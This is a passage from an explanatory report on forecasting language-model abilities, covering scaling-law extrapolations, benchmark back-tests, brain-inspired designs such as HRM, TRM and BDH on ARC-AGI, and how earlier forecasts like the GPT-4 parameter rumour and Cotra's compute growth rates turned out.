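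OpenAI also reports that a trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore its outcome. The Inverse Scaling Prize had collected this and other tasks because larger models had done worse on them. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

OpenAI lists no advance forecasts for the school and professional exams that GPT-4 also took. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of human candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. Percentiles exaggerate the change, as strict scoring does. The marks rose less sharply, from 213 to 298 out of 400. Gains also varied widely between exams. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose from 1 to 4 out of 5 in advanced school calculus, stayed at 2 in English literature, and fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 in a mathematics contest.

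### Finnveden's curves from GPT-3

Outside OpenAI, Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the published scores of eight GPT-3 models to estimate how larger ones would do on the same tests. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently many for the smaller models, so plotting scores against size would not show the best score achievable with a given amount of compute. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss and used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out what it would take to reach a lower loss.

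Guessing earns more on some tests than on others, so he rescaled every score:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

GPT-3's best result on ANLI was 40 per cent, and guessing gets 33 per cent. If scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100 per cent, GPT-3 gets only about 10 per cent.

Performance on most of the 11 categories of test improved at similar rates and along nearly straight lines. Finnveden expected it to follow S-curves eventually, slowing as it approached the maximum, but with noisy data it is impossible to tell where such a curve will bend until well after it has bent. He therefore drew both straight lines and S-curves. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90 per cent, and the S-curves were somewhat more likely to be too low than too high.

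Three kinds of test did not fit the pattern, and Finnveden drew no straight lines for them. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, the small models made no progress and the larger ones then improved very quickly. On ANLI, even the largest model had barely begun to improve, perhaps because the test's creators had selected questions that fooled earlier models, and Finnveden drew no S-curve for it either. His method was therefore weakest on the tests where a new model was most likely to do something that earlier ones could not.

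Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. PaLM broadly continued the average trend. PaLM 2 appeared to as well, but its size was known only from a press leak. His low and high estimates of its effective compute differed by a factor of 3.6, and its average score fell between the forecasts based on those estimates. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published results on only four of the more than 20 tests.

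| Test | What it asks for | GPT-4's score | Compared with Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science | 96.3% | above |
| HellaSwag | the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 95.3% | about equal |
| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | below |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 80.9% | below |

GPT-4's average score on the four tests was on the trend. Finnveden thought this might count as slightly disappointing, since he would have expected better algorithms and later training to lift GPT-4 above the curve. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because models had nearly reached the maximum on several of the tests, which left little room for the curve to be wrong. The four tests also included none of the three kinds that had been hard to extrapolate.

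One reader objected that S-curves extrapolate badly and recommended a "broken" scaling law, a formula whose slope can change partway along. Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to fit one from the last few points. Researchers faced the same choice between a simple curve and a flexible one in later studies.

With the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Finnveden's trend curves reached each score with less compute, but his brain-based forecast required more. When he added the extra training data that the law calls for to his copy of Cotra's calculation, the median compute for training a brain-sized network rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude.

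### Back-tests on models from many developers

Forecasters often back-test a method by hiding the results of some existing models and predicting them from the rest. David Owen of Epoch AI did this for BIG-Bench in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he found that training compute predicts the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual ones. Jumps on different tasks happen at different model sizes, so the average can look smooth and be a poor guide to any single task.

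*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single number for each model accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores across tests. This is useful for estimating how a model will do on one test from its results on others. However, Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method needs results from a new family of models before it can predict much about that family.

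Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score at a given time. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the common factor found by Ruan and colleagues or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The data covered 38 models and six tests. The researchers fitted each method to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

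| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best predictions used the release date, which doesn't directly measure a model's size. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. However, errors of eight to ten points are fairly large, given that some test periods were only two months long and each had few frontier models.

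A study in early 2025 used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how well agents, models that work through a task with tools, would score on three tests. For each test, it distinguished between agents with a simple set-up and agents with the best published set-up.

| Test | Kind of task | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported bugs in software | 54% | 87% |
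| Cybench | computer security exercises | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering, where an expert scores 1 | 0.73 | no forecast |

The set-up used to test a model affects its score by more than the error of any forecasting method in the back-test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple set-up and 62 per cent in the best public one. METR's tests of GPT-4 had shown a similar gap. Pimpale and colleagues also left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, as OpenAI had begun to do with o1, so they warned that their forecasts might be too low.

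They expected the best systems to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027. By then the score had become hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59 per cent of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84 per cent. A score near the forecast 87 per cent would partly reflect memory or luck, so it would be poor evidence that models had the forecast ability.

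The best guess for RE-Bench was that AI agents would match experts around December 2026, but the 95 per cent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range is too wide to help predict whether the next model will match experts.

### Laws for accuracy itself

Forecasts across many developers mix differences in data, design and later training. A single team can hold these fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

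−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for chance as in Finnveden's graphs. A and α differ from test to test. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, so a model with a Q of 50 per cent would be followed by models at 71 and 84 per cent, each using ten times as much compute as the one before.

They fitted the law to smaller training runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ's science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. A broken scaling law, the kind that Finnveden's reader had recommended, had an average error of 2.5 points, so its extra flexibility did not make the predictions more accurate here. They also extended the formula to programming problems that a model may attempt many times, and predicted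 the chance of at least one success with an average error of 2.8 points.

Many earlier forecasters worked in two stages, first predicting a proxy such as loss and then converting it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues found that several proxies tracked accuracy closely, but errors in the first stage grew in the second. The two-stage forecasts had an average error of 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct law in the same comparison. Pimpale and colleagues had found an intermediate measure helpful when forecasting from release dates. These findings are compatible because a common measure helps to compare models that different developers trained in different ways, and the models Krajewski and colleagues used did not differ in this way.

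The direct law has conditions that matter a great deal for predicting new abilities. For the main forecasts, the researchers used only models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that, for each test, the fit is unreliable below a minimum amount of compute. When they trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A curve fitted to one mixture of data therefore could not have predicted those abilities under another. A 6.7-fold increase is also small compared with the roughly 60-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

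### When the small models score zero

A forecaster predicting when an ability will first appear has to use models that do not have it yet. These models all score zero, so their scores show no trend and are consistent with many very different curves. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues for the finding that laws fitted directly to accuracy are often unreliable. It also cites evidence that lower loss does not reliably improve performance on a task, which weakens forecasts that use loss as a proxy.

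They get around the zeros by giving the models help. Each problem comes with a worked solution, and the researchers reveal part of it in one of three ways:

- They show the model the beginning of the solution.
- They show the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- They let a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

The hint level, H, is the amount of help a model gets. Without hints, the models in one series scored near zero on GSM8K if they were trained with less than 10²² FLOP. When they were shown half of the words in the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7 per cent.

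Accuracy rises smoothly with both help and compute, and more help acts much like a larger model. The researchers therefore fit a single S-curve to all the results:

accuracy = σ(b₁ × log C + b₂ × H + b₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. To forecast a larger model's score on the ordinary test, they put in its compute and set H to zero. The next table compares the errors of these forecasts with those of a standard curve, in percentage points.

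| Forecast | Actual score | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10²³ FLOP model on GSM8K, from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP | 25.9% | under 3 | 13 |
| The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics contest, from the two smallest models | 12% | 3.0 | 88.2 |
| Median over all model families and tests | | 4.3 | 21 |

The first forecast spans three orders of magnitude, the same distance our 2020 forecaster had to look beyond GPT-3. Including models trained with more compute did little to improve the standard curve, which was still 12 points off with models of up to 10²² FLOP. In the Qwen2.5 case, the curve predicted a nearly perfect score for a model that solved about one problem in eight.

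These low errors are the most impressive results in this line of work, but they all come from back-tests. The researchers concentrated on cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, where hints help most. Only one of the five families was a proper series trained on one recipe, and for that series the researchers needed several training runs for most model sizes. With only one run per size, the average error of the method that uses a stronger model rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. That method also worked poorly for the other families, so the researchers relied on partly revealed solutions there.

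Which weak model seems closest to having an ability also depends on whether one lucky success counts. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by their average success and by whether they solved each problem at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

### Known tests and unknown abilities

Forecasters have predicted loss across four orders of magnitude of compute. Average scores over many tests have also stayed close to their trends, though the errors are larger when the models come from different developers. For a single test, a team that controls the training can expect an error of a few points when predicting across about one order of magnitude of compute, provided that its small models already score above chance. Hints may make such predictions possible for tests that the small models fail completely.

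In every case, someone had to choose the test first. The hinted method also needs a worked solution to each problem, so it can estimate when models will acquire an ability only if people have already described that ability in detail. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve, because it will be difficult to find problems that people can solve and check but models have not mastered.

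The curves don't show which abilities to test for. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and call them prime candidates for future emergence, but they don't predict the order in which models will learn them. Other abilities were not on any list because they depend on a way of using models that doesn't help small ones. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning did not improve its answers to word problems until the model had about 68 billion parameters. Someone who tested this only on smaller versions would have had good reason to drop the idea, even though it became one of the main ways of improving larger models' performance.

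## What brain-inspired designs have achieved so far

Since 2025, several companies have built models around mechanisms that they attribute to the brain. These models can be used to test whether such mechanisms bring abilities that scale does not. To show that they do, a model must do something that comparable models cannot, not just score well, and it must lose that ability when the brain-like part is removed.

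### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Much of the evidence comes from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the organisation ARC Prize runs. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so factual knowledge helps little, but people often spot the rule quickly. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format and uses rules that combine several steps. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive environments where the solver has to act to discover the rules and the goal.

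ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and keeps others hidden. Scores on the hidden puzzles are more trustworthy because developers cannot adapt a model to them.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence announced a small network that it said beat much larger language models on these puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers are too shallow, because the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps they can do before each token. Writing out the reasoning adds steps, but they call this "a crutch". They say the brain reasons deeply by using the same circuits repeatedly, with slow regions guiding fast ones.

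The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) copies this with a fast module, L, and a slow module, H. The fast module updates its state at every step:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

After every T fast steps, the slow module updates once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are the lists of numbers that make up the modules' current states, and f_L and f_H are the two networks. The slow state stays fixed while the fast module works towards a stable result. Then the slow state changes, and the fast module starts again from a new position. Wang and colleagues intended this to stop the calculation from settling too early, a common problem in networks that feed their output back into themselves. Each module consists of four ordinary transformer layers, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, so HRM is largely a rearranged transformer.

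HRM runs its two modules in an outer loop of up to 16 passes. Each pass produces an answer, and the next pass starts from the modules' final states. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) multiplies four layers by three module updates per cycle, two cycles per pass and 16 passes to get the equivalent of 384 layers.

During training, HRM compares its answer with the correct one after every pass, then traces the error back only through the last update of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also considered it more plausible for a brain than tracing the error through the whole calculation.

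The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,500 times as many. HRM's developers reported that it scored 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also found the shortest path in 74.5 per cent of large mazes, while the language models they tested solved none. The developers claimed nearly perfect results on hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, but the version that achieved those results was trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 examples, HRM solved 55 per cent.

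Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the brain inside the trained HRM. They used the participation ratio, which measures roughly how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. It was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of about 3, which is close to the 2.25 they report between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The two values were almost equal in an untrained HRM, so the difference came from training. They acknowledge this evidence is only correlational, and they did not test whether HRM needs the difference to solve puzzles.

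### What produced HRM's scores

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test in which HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on those from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize found the first result impressive for such a small model but did not regard the second as meaningful progress. The first test had only 100 hidden puzzles, so chance alone can easily move a score by five points, and the drop from 40 per cent does not prove that HRM was overfitted. However, the developers had compared HRM's score on public puzzles with o3-mini-high's score on the official leaderboard, and HRM's lead disappears when it is tested on hidden puzzles.

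ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | at most about 5 points lower |
| One pass through the outer loop in place of two | 13 points lower |
| One pass in place of eight | about half the score |
| Training only on the puzzles used for evaluation, without 560 others | 31% in place of 41% |
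| 30 altered copies of each puzzle in place of 1,000 | within 4% of the best result |

The two-speed design, which gives HRM its name, contributed little. Its effect may be even smaller than five points, because HRM used more computation than the transformer of equal size.

The outer loop mattered much more. Wang and colleagues had presented repeated feedback as another feature of the brain, so the audit doesn't show that everything brain-like in HRM was useless. But engineers already had this feature, as ARC Prize points out: the earlier Universal Transformer has both a loop of this kind and a way of deciding when to stop. The loop helped mostly during training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in a single pass. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that HRM succeeds by running more passes on each puzzle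 when it answers.

HRM is also much less general than its scores suggest. When it solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It has to learn each label's rule from the examples during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle it was not trained on.

Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own label, made of 512 adjustable numbers, or parameters. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts the total for all the labels at about 449 million parameters. The usual figure of 27 million includes none of these.

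### The same idea without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought the biological arguments made it hard to see which parts of HRM were useful. In her reading, the slow state is the current answer, and the fast state is a scratchpad for working out the next one. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both. It updates the scratchpad several times, then the answer, and repeats.

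The ARC-AGI version of TRM has 7 million parameters, again excluding the labels. It scored 44.6 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5 per cent for HRM. It solved 85 per cent of the mazes. The TRM paper won the competition's first prize for papers, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

She also put some of HRM's features back into TRM and tested it on Sudokus.

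| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| TRM with the scratchpad split into several parts | 77.6% |
| TRM with twice as many layers and half as many scratchpad updates | 79.5% |
| TRM with HRM's short-cut for tracing errors | 56.5% |

The training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as closer to the brain hurt performance by far the most. TRM instead traces the error through a full round of updates, which takes more memory and has less biological support.

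Adding layers lowered TRM's score, whereas developers see the opposite in large language models. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that bigger networks memorise the examples when they have only 1,000. The best arrangement also varied by puzzle, since the version that solved 87 per cent of Sudokus solved no mazes. Her results therefore show which parts of HRM help on small puzzle collections, but they are weak evidence of how either design would perform if trained on a large body of text.

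TRM shares some of HRM's weaknesses. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), it gets every puzzle wrong if the label is missing or random. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle adds almost 11 points to its score, and it reaches most of its accuracy after the first round of recursion. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attribute HRM's gains more to repetition than to hierarchy.

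### Two speeds in a language model

The original HRM could not write text, as *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) points out, so its puzzle scores do not show how the mechanism would affect a language model. Two experiments in 2026 tested the mechanism in language models, and the results of both favour the two-speed design.

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared a language model that has a fast and a slow module with one that repeats a single block. Both had about 1.2 billion parameters. The two-speed model reached a loss of 4.18 nats, while the single-block model stayed at about 7.6 in all five runs. A loss of 7.6 means that the single-block model typically gave the correct token a probability of one in 2,000, so it had hardly learned the language. The result may therefore show that two speeds make repetition easier to train. Han does not claim that the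 design is a practical replacement for the transformer.

Sapient's own experiment is more informative, because its flat models did learn. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-speed language model with a billion parameters on 40 billion different tokens. They changed the training as well as the design. The text consisted entirely of questions or instructions with their answers, and the model had to predict only the answers. It could also process each question as a whole, rather than only from left to right. They tested these changes separately, with the same training compute for every version. MMLU consists of exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

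| Version | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, predicts answers only | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Transformer, predicts answers only, processes questions as a whole | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Two-speed model, predicts questions and answers | 43.7% | 66.2% |
| Two-speed model with both changes to training | 60.7% | 84.5% |

On MMLU, the changes to training raised the transformer's score by nearly 13 points. The two-speed design added between 3 and 8 points on MMLU, depending on how the team trained it, and between 9 and 18 on GSM8K. These are substantial gains for a change of architecture, but part of them comes from reusing layers, which a flat design can also do. On the reading test DROP, a deep transformer with 3 billion parameters scored 77.0 per cent, a flat design that reuses its layers scored 79.9, and the two-speed model scored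 82.2.

TRM's simplification, using one network for both jobs, did not work well when Sapient's team tried it in larger models. At a billion parameters, training became unstable, though this version also had fewer repetitions. At 0.6 billion parameters, the single-network version did about as well as the two-speed model but needed twice the compute.

Sapient's headline claim is of a much larger advantage than these differences. HRM-Text competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that, by its developers' estimate, used 96 to 432 times as much training compute. However, transformers that Sapient trained in the same way, with the same amount of compute, scored between 53 and 57 per cent on MMLU. Most of the reduction in compute must therefore come from the training method and the choice of training text, which resembles the tests, rather than from the brain-inspired mechanism.

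In its publicity, Sapient Intelligence (2026) said that training HRM-Text cost about $1,000 and took one day, while the paper gives $1,500 and 1.9 days. The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* quotes the chief executive, Guan Wang, as saying that scaling is reaching diminishing returns. HRM-Text doesn't test that claim, because its developers compared it with small open models, not the largest ones.

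### Connections that change while the model reads

Pathway, another AI company, designed a language model called BDH that copies how synapses change. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes BDH as a network of neurons that each act only on their neighbours. Training permanently sets some connections, while others change as the model reads. The changes follow a rule based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a connection grows stronger when one neuron helps to make another fire.

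Neuron i adds its activity, multiplied by the strength of its changeable connection to neuron j, to neuron j's input. If activity in neuron i comes just before activity in neuron j, the connection strengthens by the product of the two activities. Kosowski and colleagues compare this to reasoning with rules. If the network has just used the rule "i implies j", that rule counts for more the next time. They found individual connections that grew stronger whenever the text mentioned a particular concept.

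This works over a much shorter time than the lasting memory that language models lack, though it looks similar. Kosowski and colleagues call it working memory and say it spans up to hundreds of tokens, which they equate with minutes in a brain. They claim that BDH rivals transformers of GPT-2's design that have the same size, between 10 million and a billion parameters, and the same training text. That is a respectable result for a new design, though not a new ability.

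BDH also borrows from spiking networks. A biological neuron adds up its inputs and sends a brief pulse, or spike, once the total passes a threshold. Developers of spiking language models mainly hope to deliver existing abilities with less energy, since a silent unit needs little computation. Kosowski and colleagues show how to express BDH with spiking neurons, but the version they compared with transformers was written for ordinary graphics chips, so the comparison did not test spiking.

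In August 2026 Pathway announced a successor with 150 million parameters. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports 29.5 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. HRM and TRM scored higher, but they had trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples, whereas BDH-CQ works from the examples in its input. Pathway stresses the price, which was 57 times lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in its lowest setting, which scored 34.2 per cent. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, BDH-CQ was 11 times cheaper, so the comparison depends on what OpenAI charges as well as on how the models work. BDH-CQ also saves money by not writing out its reasoning, but a design without synapse-like updates, such as TRM, can do the same.

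Google's researchers have tried memory that changes at several speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own rate of change. The network has a range of memory blocks, rather than the one short-term and one long-term store of other designs. Some blocks change often to keep up with the current text, while others change rarely and retain what they have learned. The researchers combined these blocks with a version of Titans, an earlier Google design whose memory is a small network that keeps adjusting its weights as it reads. They call the result Hope and report better continual learning and reasoning over long texts, with competitive performance on general tasks.

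Hope is the closest of the designs described here to the mechanism that both Byrnes and Hendrycks et al. say is missing. But *Nested Learning* also explains forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network must discard old information to make room for new. If so, slower memory blocks delay forgetting but don't prevent it. A reported gain on continual learning tests also falls far short of showing that a model can learn a job over several months.

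### Beside general language models

General language models have improved much faster on the ARC-AGI puzzles than the brain-inspired designs have. The table's scores come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, the developers, ARC Prize's audit and two reports from 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* gives the score for GPT-5.2 Pro, and TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* gives the scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

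| System | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high (2025) | general | 34.5% | 3.0% | leaderboard |
| Grok 4 (2025) | general | 66.7% | 16.0% | leaderboard |
| HRM (2025) | brain-inspired | 32% | 2% | hidden |
| TRM (2025) | HRM without the biology | 44.6% | 7.8% | public |
| BDH-CQ (2026) | brain-inspired | 29.5% | | public |
| Vakde's model | small transformer | 44% | 7% | public |
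| Cognizant's model (2026) | small transformer | about 76% | about 17% | public |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | general | | 54.2% | leaderboard |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | general | 97–98% | | leaderboard |

Small transformers are a fairer comparison than large ones. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card and matched TRM. The IT company Cognizant reports a much higher score in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), where a transformer with 75 million parameters reached 76% after about four hours on one chip. Its developers had adapted it to two-dimensional grids and included an example pair in its input. If independent tests confirm the result, the best small model on this test owes its success to knowledge of the puzzles' format rather than of the brain.

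So far only general models have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, though Pathway has announced plans to try it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the software ARC Prize uses to connect any company's model to the test and the fair basis for comparing models. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Better handling of context outside the network raised the score by 37 points, which supports those who expect engineers to find substitutes for the brain's memory.

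The leading companies do not publish their designs in full, so we can only infer that Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are ordinary transformers. One of them may contain a mechanism much like those of HRM or Hope, so their success does not establish that ordinary transformers have beaten brain-inspired designs. Their scores do show that these abilities can appear without a brain-inspired design being publicly announced first.

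### The experiment that would decide

Defenders of the new designs reply that nobody has yet tested them fairly. GPT-2 was also unimpressive compared with its successors, and Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the hope that BDH-CQ will become more capable as it gets larger. *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) interviews Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about models that reason internally and learn from experience. The defenders' reply is reasonable, since the comparisons described here stop at a few billion parameters, but it is a forecast that still needs to be tested.

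Researchers would train two series of models that differ only in whether they have the mechanism, using the same text, the same compute at each step and equal effort on tuning. They would train several sizes in each series, ideally over two or three orders of magnitude of compute, and fit a curve to each series.

If a model with the mechanism always needs a third of the compute to reach a given score, the mechanism is useful, but a developer without it can catch up by using three times as much. If the mechanism instead cuts compute by half in small models and by nine tenths in large ones, small experiments understate its value, as its defenders claim. The strongest result would be an ability that models with the mechanism gain while models without it stay at chance at every size. The tests would have to measure that ability. For example, no ARC-AGI puzzle requires a model to remember a new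 skill weeks later.

Sapient's comparison with transformers at equal compute comes closest to this experiment, but it covers essentially one compute budget. Extending it to larger budgets would not be very expensive. Training HRM-Text took about 10²¹ FLOP and $1,500, so at the same price per FLOP, a run with 100 times the compute, a third of what GPT-3 used, would cost about $150,000.

Pathway says that in early experiments its design followed the same kind of scaling law as transformers, at sizes from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. TechRadar reports this without figures. If the two scaling curves also have the same slope, the design's lead over transformers will not grow with model size, and its larger models will differ from transformers more in price than in ability.

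## How dated forecasts about successor models turned out

Nobody knows yet how well brain-inspired designs will perform at larger scales. For ordinary language models, the target dates of many forecasts have passed, and other forecasts depend on a number that someone has since measured.

### A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses

The most widely repeated forecast based on brain size was that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. It dates from August 2021, when the chip company Cerebras announced a computer cluster for very large networks. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) quotes the company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, as promising "brain-scale neural networks". Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the 120 trillion parameters with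 the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The largest models at the time had about a trillion parameters. Cerebras had not trained a network with 120 trillion, and Feldman told the journalist Will Knight, in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021), that the company had only tested the hardware with synthetic parameters.

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a blogger traces the figure of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 to Knight's article and admits to having helped spread it. By January 2023, posts contrasting this supposed size with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were widespread on Twitter. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the figure "complete bullshit". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, he had hinted as early as September 2021 that GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3 more in efficiency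 and data quality than in size.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the outside estimate of its training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, makes 100 trillion parameters very unlikely for a network that uses all of them on every token. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that much compute would train such a network on only 33 billion tokens, a ninth of what GPT-3 was trained on. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 60,000 times the estimate. A sparse network could have more parameters for the same compute, so Altman's denial is better evidence than the compute estimate against a sparse network of that size.

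The rumour that GPT-4 would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses was wrong, and it named no ability that the model would have. GPT-4 did improve greatly on GPT-3, so anyone who had expected a remarkable model because of the synapse count could feel vindicated, even though their reason was wrong. Forecasts that depend on a model's size can't be scored if its developer doesn't disclose that size. Branwen expected models to master WinoGrande by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on it, but outsiders don't know how many parameters it has.

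### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's date for transformative AI is decades away, but it depends on how fast effective compute grows, which people can already check. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 comparison, based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and hardware prices, though she left out the lengthening of training runs. Her large error was expecting algorithms to make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as effective every year, when the real factor was about 3.

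Alexander estimates the gap at twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap will take 12 / log₁₀ g years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Cotra's rates for the early 2020s | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Actual growth in compute, Cotra's rate for algorithms | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
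| Cotra's growth in compute, actual rate for algorithms | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Actual growth in both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The second row is higher than the first because Cotra expected spending to rise fastest before 2025. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the second row and the last. The last row assumes that the recent pace continues, which would require a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2032, about 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's. It is uncertain whether any developer will pay for that.

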